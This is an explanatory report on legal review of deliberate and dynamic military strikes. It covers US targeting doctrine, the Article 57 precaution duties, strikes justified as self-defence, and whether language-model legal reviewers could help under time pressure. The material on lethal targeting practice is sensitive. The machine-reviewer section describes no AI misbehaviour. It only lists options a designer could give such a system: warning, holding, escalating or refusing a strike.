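# Time pressure in dynamic targeting and the speed of machine legal review

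## What are deliberate and dynamic targeting, and what does a legal review check?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and which weapon or other means to use. US forces distinguish two kinds by the time available. In deliberate targeting, they plan strikes against known targets in advance, usually over days, weeks or months. In dynamic targeting, they decide on strikes against targets that appear or change too late for the planned process, often in minutes or hours. In both cases, a legal review before the strike checks that the attack complies with the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customary rules on the conduct of war (US documents call it the law of war). The review also checks compliance with the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how a particular force may use its weapons. Many states separately review whether each new weapon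 is lawful in itself.

A military lawyer, the legal adviser, conducts the review and advises the commander on the strike but does not approve or veto it. In US forces this is a judge advocate, or JAG. A lawyer with ten minutes has far less information than one with three weeks, which is one reason for the interest in machine reviewers, programs that would judge whether a strike is lawful and object to an unlawful one before it happened.

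An invented case shows how the time available affects targeting. An armed group assembles rockets in a former garage on the edge of a town. A clinic is eighty metres away, and families live across the road.

Suppose first that an analyst notices the garage three weeks before anyone intends to strike it. The analyst opens a target folder, and a drone spends days filming who comes and goes. The footage shows that children play in the road until dusk and that the clinic closes at eight. Other intelligence agencies check the analyst's assessment of the building. Staff compare the site with the no-strike list, a register of protected places, and find the clinic on it but not the garage. A board that includes a legal adviser considers whether the garage is a lawful target and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Weapons specialists compare several bombs, forecast the civilian harm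 from each, and choose a small one to be dropped at two in the morning. The commander approves the strike.

Now suppose nobody has heard of the garage. At four in the afternoon, a drone crew on another task sees men lifting what look like rockets onto a lorry in the yard. The driver starts the engine, and the operations centre has about ten minutes to act. One analyst compares the objects with stored images while another checks the coordinates against the no-strike list. The legal adviser, in the same room, asks what else the objects could be and who is in the road. A specialist makes a quick forecast of the harm from the one bomb the nearest aircraft carries, and the commander decides whether to strike.

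The dynamic strike raised every legal question that the deliberate one had. Someone still had to identify the target, check the list, forecast the harm, look for a way to reduce it and consult the rules of engagement. But the staff no longer had days of film, a second opinion from outside, or a choice of bomb and hour. Official doctrine makes a similar distinction. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the two kinds of targeting differ in the timing of their steps, not in substance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the 2018 doctrine for all the US services, applies the same general standards of diligence to both but accepts that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it.

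### The targeting cycle and its six dynamic steps

US planners work through a joint targeting cycle of six phases. In the first, the commander sets objectives and guidance. In the second, staff develop possible targets and rank them. In the third, specialists work out which weapons or other means would have the intended effect on each target, and what side effects they would cause. In the fourth, the commander approves a list and assigns forces. In the fifth, the units plan and carry out their missions, and in the sixth, analysts assess the results. The main legal check, called validation, takes place in the second phase, when a board or similar body confirms that each candidate target complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Before validation, the commander can choose to ask intelligence agencies to vet a target that staff could easily have mischaracterised, but their answers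 are not binding.

According to the U.S. Air Force, planners usually need 72 to 96 hours to prepare an air tasking order, which then governs about 24 hours of flying, so about five orders are in progress at any time. Targets that turn up after the day's order has gone out are handled through dynamic targeting. Either process could apply to the garage, a fixed building, and the Air Force warns against the common assumption that deliberate targeting is for fixed targets and dynamic targeting for mobile ones. On-call targets combine the two processes. Staff plan the attack deliberately but set no time for it, and normally carry it out by the dynamic procedure once the target appears.

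The vast majority of US targeting in the two decades before 2022 was dynamic, according to Todd Huntley, a former Navy judge advocate who advised special operations task forces between 2006 and 2016 (Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*).

Within the fifth phase of the larger cycle, dynamic targeting has six steps of its own: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The phrase goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the earth's surface; the last two verbs came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The sequence is still standard. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) allots one hour of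 the ten-day course to these six steps and one to the law of war.

In the find step, sensors detect something and staff classify it as a possible target for immediate action, a possible target that can wait for the deliberate process, or not a target. If it is not a target, they discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. In the fix step, staff use more sensors to confirm the target's identity and exact position, and they estimate how long it will remain open to attack. In the track step, they keep it under observation. If the sensors lose it, staff have to repeat the fix step and perhaps also the find step.

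The legal check comes in the fourth of six steps, which doctrine calls "target". Operations staff first validate the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and is not otherwise restricted. The step also includes choosing a weapon, estimating civilian harm, keeping friendly forces clear and obtaining the commander's approval. The Air Force notes that this step can be the longest because it has so many requirements. In the fifth step, "engage", the crew receives the order and works with its controllers to keep checking the target's identity until the weapon is released. In the sixth, "assess", analysts judge the result.

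The steps can overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let staff begin, and even complete, the work of the target step during the earlier ones. In the ten-minute case, the lawyer could read the rules of engagement while the analysts are still studying the lorry. That saves minutes, but the opinion that the strike is lawful is then conditional on the objects being rockets. If the identification changes, somebody has to notice that the opinion no longer applies. Coordination can take even less time when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, because its crew may be able to complete all six steps alone, with a much shorter approval process.

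### Time-sensitive targets and self-defence strikes

Dynamic targeting overlaps with the category of time-sensitive targets, which the commander wants struck at once because they are fleeting or dangerous. In US practice, only the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, can give a target this label. The Joint Chiefs' examples are a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force and a wanted enemy leader who has just been located. Because the label concerns priority, staff can plan for such a target weeks ahead, and many dynamic targets never receive it. The U.S. Air Force observes that people also apply the term to important targets that are not urgent, such as an enemy headquarters, and warns that the confusion can affect decisions on whether and how to strike.

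A self-defence strike responds to a hostile act, such as gunfire at US troops, or to demonstrated hostile intent, meaning conduct that gives reason to believe an attack is imminent. Huntley treats self-defence as a justification for a strike, not a third kind of targeting. These strikes follow dynamic targeting procedures, with fewer restrictions. They often need no formal estimate of civilian harm, and a specially trained soldier on the spot may make a rougher "field" estimate instead. The highest-ranking person on the ground may have authority to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general officer's approval. Any lawyer involved sits in the operations centre that coordinates the aircraft. For strikes in defence of partner forces, the secretary of defense or the president must grant the authority before commanders can delegate it.

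The no-strike list has a similar shortcut. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that later editions have replaced, required staff to check dynamic targets against the list like any others. Ordinarily, only the regional commander or a delegate could remove a site before a strike. This removal procedure did not apply when intelligence confirmed that the enemy was using the site for a military purpose and the need to strike was time-sensitive, or when troops were taking fire from the site.

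These exemptions are only from paperwork and levels of approval. Self-defence strikes must still follow the law of armed conflict, including the rule against excessive civilian harm and the duty to take precautions.

### The questions a review asks

US doctrine lists five principles of the law of war: military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honour. For a single strike with an ordinary weapon, the reviewer has to answer four questions.

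A legal review checks whether the target is lawful. Under the rule of distinction, attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A garage is normally a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if an armed group makes rockets there, and it may regain its protection if the group moves out.

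Countries interpret the rule somewhat differently, so a reviewer has to know which interpretation applies. The United States treats military equipment, military bases and objects that contain military objectives as lawful targets without a separate test of military advantage. It also counts objects that sustain an enemy's capacity to make war as lawful targets, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the treaty definition does not expressly mention them.

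The factual half of the question is positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the person or object to be attacked is a lawful target. In the dynamic sequence, the fix step produces this identification, as Italy also says in a national note to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016). The identification can be based on camera images, electronic signals or other sensor data. There is no agreed percentage for "reasonable certainty". *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes a tendency in abstract discussions to imagine a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", and offers a framework for thinking about uncertainty.

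The second question is proportionality. An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit of measurement. Civilians whom the enemy uses as human shields still count as civilians in this comparison, provided they are not taking part in hostilities.

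The collateral damage estimate gives commanders one side of the comparison by forecasting the civilian harm a given weapon would cause at a given place. The 2015 instruction set out five levels of analysis, from an initial look to a forecast of casualties. According to Huntley, the method cannot capture civilians who happen to pass through or secondary explosions. Both matter at the garage, where there are children in the road and rockets on the lorry. The estimate also does not settle the legal question, because the Joint Chiefs rule out deciding on a strike by a numerical process alone. Even a small amount of expected harm can be excessive if the target has little military value.

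Third, the review checks whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions, meaning the steps to verify a target and spare civilians that are practicable in the circumstances, including the time available. These may include using a smaller bomb, attacking at a different hour, making another pass with the drone or warning residents, although no warning is necessary where the attack depends on surprise. Even after the commander approves the attack, those in charge must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Because feasibility depends partly on the time available, time pressure affects both what this rule requires and how well staff can apply it.

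Finally, the review checks whether the rules of engagement allow the strike. These rules may be stricter than the law of war but never looser, so they can forbid a lawful strike. They may require a higher commander to approve strikes on certain targets, or prohibit a type of weapon. Some strikes with a high forecast of civilian harm need approval from the secretary of defense or the president.

Only the last of these questions can sometimes be settled from documents alone. The others depend on intelligence. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* makes this argument about the choice of objective, proportionality and precautions. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict.) If the lorry is carrying pipes but is mistakenly reported to be carrying rockets, a reviewer will approve the attack even if their reasoning is perfect.

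### Machine reviewers

Decision-support systems already find, rank or describe targets for the people who make the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff encourage commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, but insist on due diligence in the analysis. The familiar danger with decision-support systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Unlike these systems, a machine legal reviewer would test a proposed strike against the four questions.

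The most likely candidate is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and can use this to answer questions and apply written rules to facts described to it. Such a model can answer at once, or it can reason first, writing out intermediate steps (what the object is, who is nearby, which rule applies) before it gives a verdict. Its reasoning budget is the amount of text or computing time it may use for these steps. Latency is the time between asking a reviewer a question and getting a usable answer, and a fast check is a legality check that must finish within seconds and so uses few facts or little reasoning. The effect of an objection depends on the powers the system's designers give it. It could warn the commander but let the strike go ahead, hold the strike until a person responds, escalate the case to a higher authority,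 or refuse, so that the system does not carry out its part of the attack. A warning resembles a lawyer's advice, but a refusal goes further than anything a legal adviser can do. Its nearest human parallel is a soldier's duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary sense who knows the facts.

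## How do military lawyers review a strike in minutes or seconds?

US forces usually run dynamic strikes through a joint operations centre or a strike cell, a room that specialists staff day and night. The legal adviser sits there with the intelligence analysts, the weapons specialists and the officer who can approve the strike, and reviews it mainly by asking them questions.

### Questions in the strike cell

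Huntley, who advised one of these cells, describes a review that begins with positive identification of the target. In Huntley's experience, the lawyer often did little more at this step than ask how recently the intelligence had been collected, how reliable its source was, and how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

Huntley also asked staff for "specific and articulable facts", a phrase US courts use for what a police officer needs before stopping a suspect. In the invented garage example, an analyst who reported rockets would have to describe what on the screen looked like a rocket and explain what connected the yard to the armed group. The answers either confirmed the analysis or exposed a gap in it.

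Lawyers need to ask similar questions about claims of hostile intent. A former officer told the New York Times that, under a broad reading of the term, US forces could in some cases attack a car driving miles from friendly troops. Huntley replies that forces would need more intelligence before attacking such a car. Has anyone intercepted a conversation showing that the people in it are fighters on their way to an attack? Did it leave a known bomb factory? Have analysts watched it carry fighters to the front before?

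The lawyer then considers the weapon. The specialists explain why they chose it and how the aircraft would use it, and the lawyer asks whether another weapon or precaution would achieve the commander's purpose with less harm to civilians. Huntley warns lawyers against replacing the specialists' judgement with their own.

To give useful advice on proportionality, the lawyer has to know what the commander hopes to gain from the strike, how the specialists estimated the collateral damage and what intelligence they used. Huntley contrasts this with a scene in the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a commander calls for her lawyer moments before a drone strike. Advice from someone who did not understand the process and its inputs would be "merely a guess". Huntley therefore expects lawyers to attend the planning meetings and sit on the operations floor, and thinks a lawyer who waits in an office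 for questions has failed. This preparation takes much longer than the ten minutes of a dynamic review.

Air Force doctrine also relies on preparation. The U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center* tells lawyers to anticipate the legal problems of time-sensitive targets so that they can give critical advice on dynamic targets "immediately". Its list of what to consider is close to Huntley's, but it also tells lawyers to look for safeguards against hitting friendly troops and to help make sure that the right commander has approved the strike.

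Colonel James Bitzes was the chief legal adviser at the combined air operations centre (CAOC), which directed coalition air power over Iraq and Afghanistan. He led a team of four Air Force lawyers, at least one of whom was on the operations floor at all times, according to Kurle's *Lawyers provide operational advice to CAOC commanders*. The specialists needed for a strike worked on it simultaneously and had to finish in minutes. Bitzes said this speed did not mean cutting procedures short, because everyone who was needed concentrated on the one strike. Kurle was a public affairs officer for the command, so this is the official account.

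### Advice as a bottom line

Military lawyers gave a less confident account to Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University who spent much of a decade studying air targeting by the United States and Israel. Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other people with targeting experience, and summarised the findings in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021). Lawyers described themselves as "fact happy" on planned targets, meaning they had plenty of intelligence and trusted it, but they often acknowledged serious gaps in the intelligence and in their own understanding of the situation when targets were dynamic.

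Lack of time also changes how lawyers give advice. They learn to put the "bottom line up front", opening with the conclusion and giving reasons only if someone has time to hear them. Commanders encourage this by asking yes-or-no questions such as "can we go ahead?". A bare yes omits the assumptions behind it, so others in the room may not notice when an assumption stops being true.

The fastest reviews in Jones's account took place at a special operations task force in Baghdad, whose commander cleared many thousands of strikes against the Islamic State group. Military lawyers, the controllers who direct aircraft onto targets, and other specialists each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When every paddle showed green, the commander authorised the strike. "Sometimes it took seconds," an official who had worked there told Jones. Because the commander waited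 for every paddle to turn green, the lawyers had something close to a veto, though not a formal one.

These quick reviews were not necessarily careless, since a lawyer who has watched a target for an hour may need only a few seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. Jones gives no count of red paddles and no error rate, so it is hard to tell how much checking preceded the green ones.

Other lawyers had no such preparation. Pagers and phone calls woke them in the middle of the night, and they had to make split-second decisions with limited information, like the lawyer in the film. In a separate essay, Jones adds that they often had no real time for deliberation or a second opinion. One described being "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". These interviews cannot establish how often lawyers worked in such conditions, but they show that a strike's legal review may have been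 very thin. In *The Kill Chain (II)*, a chapter of his book on military lawyers, Jones argues that the speed of dynamic targeting affects both what lawyers advise and whether they can advise at all.

### How common dynamic strikes are

Jones estimates that about 85 per cent of targets in the US-led campaign against the Islamic State group were dynamic between the start of the campaign in 2014 and late 2021. He cautions that published figures on US air strikes are difficult to separate into dynamic and deliberate strikes. His estimate fits Huntley's recollection that the vast majority of US targeting in those two decades was dynamic.

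That campaign was against an enemy with few fixed bases, but exercises suggest that deliberate targeting would play no larger part against a conventional army. Mark Odom, a retired brigadier general who mentors US Army headquarters in training, has seen divisions (formations of roughly ten thousand soldiers or more) prepare deliberate plans for large simulated wars. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, he writes that they "uniformly cast aside" these plans on the day of execution and strike whatever they find.

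Odom explains that some commanders consider the deliberate process unachievable and too rigid. Satellites and drones have also made it easy to move the search for targets by tens or even hundreds of kilometres, so staff depend less on predicting where the enemy will be. But the dynamic process has limited capacity, because the intelligence officer who passes targets to the artillery can handle only so many an hour. Odom expects that a war against Russia or China, with more targets and too few munitions, would require a more deliberate approach. If so, the share of dynamic strikes could fall. Divisions do not yet record the results of the two kinds of strike separately, so they cannot tell which process works better for them.

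### When no lawyer takes part

The law of armed conflict requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. It does not require a lawyer's advice on every targeting decision, as Army lawyers Nate Bankson and Michael Keoni Medici point out in the Lieber Institute's *The Place of Judge Advocates on the Next Battlefield* (2023). Many strikes go ahead without legal advice.

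In *The JAG in the Arena*, Air Force lawyer DeSon writes that most military operations take place with no lawyer present. In October 2015, a US gunship mistakenly fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. No lawyer was on board, but a sensor operator complained during the mission that someone was being "very vague" and that the target might be "people with weapons or just anybody". A lawyer in Huntley's position would have asked for specific facts at that point. DeSon thinks the useful question is whether the process failed to get the right advice to the right people in time.

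Even at a headquarters, the lawyer may be unavailable. Jones mentions lawyers who were at the gym, in the shower or across the base when a difficult decision came up. For this reason, the air operations centre at Al Udeid air base in Qatar moved its lawyers' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor. When several operations run at once, the lawyer has to choose between them. Personal relations also affect access. Some commanders keep a lawyer beside them around the clock, while others prefer to reach one by pager. In the 1991 war against Iraq, one leading air force planner expelled the lawyer from the group that chose targets because of a "clash of personalities".

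A commander can also reject the lawyer's advice. Jones documents a case in Afghanistan in which a lawyer made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander ordered the strike anyway. The vehicles were carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting. The lawyer's analysis was sound, and a faster or more accurate reviewer with the same advisory role would have made no difference.

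#### Self-defence claims

Troops who say they are acting in self-defence can avoid most of the ordinary process. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) argues that US forces routinely did this against the Islamic State group. Its main example is a strike near Baghuz, Syria, on 18 March 2019. Partner fighters reported that they were under attack and that there were no civilians in the area. A US special operations commander on the ground radioed a fighter jet, which dropped three 500-pound bombs. The New York Times later reported that about 70 people had died, mainly women and children.

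The Air Force command in Qatar did not know the strike was coming, according to Firstpost's *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians*. An intelligence officer watching from the operations centre called over an Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, only after the strike. According to The Irish Times' *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*, Korsak eventually wrote to Senate staff that senior officials had "intentionally and systematically circumvented the deliberate strike process".

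US Central Command, which was responsible for the campaign, maintained that these were proportional and "legitimate self-defense strikes", according to *US says Syria airstrike investigated by NYT 'legitimate'*. In May 2022, the Defense Department acknowledged faults in its initial handling of the case. Human Rights Watch criticised the department for holding no one accountable.

How often this happened is uncertain. Waldman and Paradis cite an Air Force officer who told the New York Times that self-defence strikes made up about 80 per cent of US sorties by late 2018. Huntley cautions that a high number is not suspicious in itself. The enemy fought from civilian buildings without uniforms or bases, and American troops accompanied partner forces into combat, so more Americans came under attack. The officer's estimate does not distinguish real emergencies from strikes labelled self-defence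 for convenience.

Some self-defence strikes still go through the operations centre. In 2018, about 500 Russian mercenaries and pro-government fighters attacked 40 American special operators at Deir al-Zour in Syria. The orders for the air strikes that stopped them appear to have gone through the centre in Qatar, where lawyers work. Waldman and Paradis propose automatic audits after any strike that skips the standard process, so that troops would have less reason to claim self-defence falsely.

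#### Too many strikes

A large war might produce more strikes than military lawyers can review. US Army leaders are preparing for about 1,500 targets a day in a European war, according to Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026). That is slightly more than one a minute. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 250 hours a day, which would require 21 lawyers working twelve-hour shifts without a break.

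An army could find 21 lawyers, but placing one beside every officer who can order a strike is harder. An enemy who detects a command post can shell it within minutes, so commanders want small, scattered posts that make little use of radio. Bankson and Medici describe an exercise in which an Army corps spread its headquarters over several sites, each with its own decision makers, and the decision makers outnumbered the lawyers. They expect speed and delegation to end up "practically eliminating an attorney from dynamic legal reviews". Senior military lawyers Rob Borcherding and Drew Kernan likewise predict in the Lieber Institute's *Large-Scale Combat Operations Symposium* (2023) that lawyers will lack the capacity to advise on every major strike.

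Some Army lawyers want units to prepare to work without them. A target report may now go from the sensor to a lawyer at a command post and then to the unit that will fire. In *Empowering Army Leaders* (2026), Smith proposes training officers in the law well enough that the report can skip the lawyer, partly because each radio transmission helps the enemy find the command post. Smith adds that brigade lawyers already seldom work in the forward command posts that control much of the fighting, but bases this on one interview with a lawyer who observes exercises.

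Three Army officers, Milford Beagle, Joseph Berger and Jack Einhorn, published an imaginary case in 2025 that *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) examines at length. In the case, a Major Casey has to decide whether to bomb what look like apartment buildings that probably contain important enemy weapons. The strike could kill tens of civilians, or as many as a hundred. Casey goes through the principles of the law of war alone and concludes that the strike is lawful, but still hesitates. The major wants to consult a lawyer but cannot reach one, and the link to division headquarters has been down for four hours.

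### Weapons that fire within seconds

Some defensive weapons leave no time even for Casey's private review. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Many navies carry the American Phalanx gun for this purpose. In automatic mode, its radar detects and tracks an approaching object, and the gun fires if the object's speed and course match preset criteria. A person can switch the mode off but does not have to approve each burst.

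Lawyers do all their work on such a weapon in advance and do not review individual shots. They review whether the weapon is lawful, and they can advise on its settings and on the conditions in which a crew may switch it to automatic. This is easiest to justify when almost anything that meets the weapon's criteria is a missile and few civilians are nearby. If an airliner or a friendly aircraft also met the criteria, the earlier review would protect it only if the lawyers had foreseen the case.

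Lawyers also do some of their work on dynamic strikes in advance. Waldman and Paradis note that US doctrine requires lawyers' general input on the system by which commanders approve dynamic strikes, even when they cannot take part in a particular decision. The air operations centre's lawyers prepared training material for aircrews and controllers. Bankson and Medici want soldiers to learn the law as they learn marksmanship, well before they meet the enemy. General John Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, recalled that in Afghanistan "the lawyer always got a say", usually after some discussion around a map. Murray told Breaking Defense (2021) that commanders in a future war of missiles and robots would not have even 30 seconds for that.

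### The alternative to a machine reviewer

The value of a machine reviewer depends on who would otherwise review the strike. If an analyst notices the garage three weeks ahead, a board with a lawyer and outside analysts would review it and have time to send questions back, so a verdict within seconds would add little. In the ten-minute case, the reviewer may be a lawyer who has been on the operations floor since morning, knows what the commander wants and can ask the analyst about the objects on the lorry. A program that received only a short written summary would have less information than that lawyer.

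For many strikes, though, the alternative to machine review is a lawyer who has just woken up, or no lawyer at all. A machine could be an improvement in those cases even if its review fell far short of a full one. To help Major Casey, it would have to run on equipment at the major's post, because the link to headquarters is down. Like Casey, it would also lack information about who was inside the buildings.

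Casey's one remaining safeguard is the hesitation. Modirzadeh writes that some military lawyers see such a pause as a harmful habit from earlier wars, while for others it may be the last chance for moral and legal reflection. A machine that objected to the strike would give Casey a reason to hold fire, but one that wrongly judged the strike lawful could end the hesitation and leave the people in the buildings worse off than if no machine had reviewed the strike.

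## What does the law require when there is little time?

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum time for a decision to attack, so Major Casey could lawfully decide in one minute or in four hours. The law does require care, and how much depends partly on the time available. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Schmitt (2024) writes in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, an analysis of invented targeting problems, that the United States is not among the 174 states that have ratified the protocol but accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

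### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. It then gives three duties to anyone who plans or decides on an attack:

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
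- They must refrain from any attack that they can expect to cause excessive civilian harm.

The word "feasible" appears in the first two duties but not in the third. A commander who has ten minutes to stop the lorry at the garage may therefore do without days of drone film. But if the expected harm to the children in the road would be excessive, the commander must not strike, even if the lorry will get away. Wolf (2025) reads the article the same way in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. On that reading, the military disadvantage of taking a precaution can justify omitting it only if the attack would still satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality.

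The duty to verify does not require certainty. Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that an attacker must use the most effective means reasonably available and, in case of doubt, get more information before attacking. Quéguiner considers a bombing raid on mere suspicion a violation in itself, but accepts a faster analysis for targets that appear suddenly if it is based on criteria set in advance and leaves room for practical precautions.

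The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also binds the people who carry it out. It applies if the target proves to be protected or the civilian harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces seldom travelled in such large convoys. The planners suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. NATO cancelled the attack after receiving a report of both military and civilian vehicles. Quéguiner approves of the suspension but adds that the planners could still be liable for not doubting the target before the first strikes.

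An attack can sometimes be stopped even after the weapon is in the air. In another case from the same war, a pilot who had fired at a radar site noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into a wood.

Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to questions of proportionality. Some argue that a tank driver or pilot sees only part of an operation and cannot judge the military advantage of the whole. A crew may see no point in destroying one bridge, even though destroying every bridge on the river would halt an army. Quéguiner accepts this difficulty but rejects the conclusion that crews may simply trust their orders. A driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must hold fire until they leave or a superior confirms the order in light of the new facts.

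Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage.

### Feasibility and good faith

A later treaty on mines and booby traps makes feasibility depend on all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Time is one of these circumstances. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, suggests measuring both the time needed to gather more information and the time available before the military advantage changes or the danger to friendly forces becomes immediate.

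At the garage, a second look by the drone might take three minutes, and the lorry will leave in ten. The second look is feasible unless the drone is urgently needed elsewhere. An outside agency's opinion might take two hours, so the staff could wait for it only if the drone can follow the lorry. They would then have until they lose sight of the lorry or someone prepares to fire the rockets, and by then the lorry may also be far from the clinic. A reviewer should therefore ask what would be lost by waiting, as well as how many minutes remain.

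The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, the main US guide to this law, requires decision-makers to assess information in good faith. A July 2023 revision specified that they must honestly and genuinely believe the target is a military objective and must use professional judgement that is reasonable in the circumstances. Voss reads this as a test of both sincerity and reasonableness, but notes that the law professor Geoffrey Corn has pointed out other possible readings. Under one of them, only the commander's sincere belief matters, so a careless but honest commander would pass.

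Lawyers judge the decision on the information available at the time. If the rockets turn out to be pipes, that alone does not make the strike unlawful. A commander who bombs the lorry on a guess has failed to verify the target, even if rockets are later found in the wreckage.

The 2023 revision also tells commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual previously denied that any such presumption existed. A lack of time cannot overcome the presumption, because it is not information about the target. If the staff know only that a lorry is leaving a yard, they have to treat it as civilian, even if it will soon be gone.

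But the presumption does not require them to remove every doubt. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes a passage that allows an attack despite some doubt if the decision-maker acts in good faith, takes feasible precautions to verify the target and follows the other rules. When it announced the revision, the Department of Defense emphasised that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity wars.

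The manual lists the factors that affect how much doubt is too much: the time and resources reasonably available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the military advantage. It does not explain how to weigh them.

In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012), Corn, a former army lawyer, had earlier tried to give the test more structure. Corn points out that the same legal test applies to a soldier's split-second choice, a headquarters' hurried decision and a long-prepared attack. One US Marine commander described the soldier's version as a three-second decision, with one second for "Can I" and two for "Should I". Corn proposes borrowing from US law on police searches, in which officers need more information to justify a greater intrusion. Huntley's demand for "specific and articulable facts" comes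 from the lower end of that scale, since an arrest requires stronger grounds. A machine reviewer would also need a scale of this kind, but neither the treaty nor the manual provides one that a programmer could copy.

### Reactive and proactive artillery fire

Counterfire, or fire directed at enemy artillery, shows how the standard changes with the time available. In reactive counterfire, a unit attacks guns that have just fired. In proactive counterfire, it looks for guns and attacks them before they fire. Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer and law student, compares the two in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026).

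Both kinds of fire easily meet the requirement that the target be a military objective, because enemy artillery always is one. But modern guns move soon after firing, so they may have already left the position the crew is about to shell.

Suppose a radar traces incoming shells to a gun in a field beside a farmhouse. The unit under fire may have only a minute or two before the gun moves, and its soldiers are in danger while it waits. Ezekannagha argues that the law permits reduced precautions here, provided that the commander acts in good faith on the incomplete information available. If analysts instead find the gun under a net before it has fired, they have time to study its movements, confirm that it is not a decoy and find out who lives in the farmhouse. These steps are then feasible, so the law requires them.

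This contrast is Ezekannagha's interpretation. The *Law of War Manual* recognises that the time available affects what proportionality requires in practice, but the law has no separate rules for reactive and proactive fire and no minimum list of precautions for either. The labels can also mislead, because a proactive crew may have to hurry if the enemy gun starts to move, and a reactive crew may have time to spare if the gun has broken down.

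Ezekannagha also recommends that, before any shooting starts, units regularly check the databases and the commander's guidance in their targeting software, name a person responsible for keeping them current, and decide who may change the no-strike list or the settings for estimating civilian harm. A crew with 60 seconds cannot check whether the farmhouse is missing from the database, but somebody could have checked the week before. Much of the care that the law requires for a hurried shot may therefore have to be taken long before it.

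### When the attacker creates the urgency

In reactive counterfire, the deadline depends on the enemy gun, but in other cases the attacker sets it. For example, an army may use software to find targets faster than its staff can examine them, and then say that there was no time to examine them properly.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances but argues that no party should benefit from a shortage of time that it created itself. On this view, if a party chose an AI-enabled method that shortened the time for verification, the shortage cannot excuse a missing precaution. The briefing cites the fast tempo of US strikes on Iran in 2026 as one reason for concern.

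Human Rights Watch wrote the briefing to persuade governments to suspend the use of AI as a basis for targeting decisions. For this step, it cites a law journal article on AI in targeting rather than a treaty provision or a judgment. Article 57 does not mention urgency that the attacker created.

There are also strong reasons to treat speed as a legitimate military interest. A force that strikes quickly can destroy missile launchers before they fire or stop an enemy from regrouping, and delay may get its soldiers killed. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military cost, and includes slower operations, delayed launches and fewer processed targets among the costs a state may consider. If lost tempo counts as a military cost, a commander can sometimes lawfully forgo a further check to strike sooner.

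The two positions conflict less if we look at when each decision was made. Article 57 binds those who plan attacks as well as those who finally approve them, and it covers the choice of methods. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, including when a force decides how it will distinguish targets from civilians. On this view, choosing between slower human analysts and faster AI is a decision about precautions. If the slower method leads to fewer mistakes, the commander has to justify giving it up, and a specific military need for speed may be enough.

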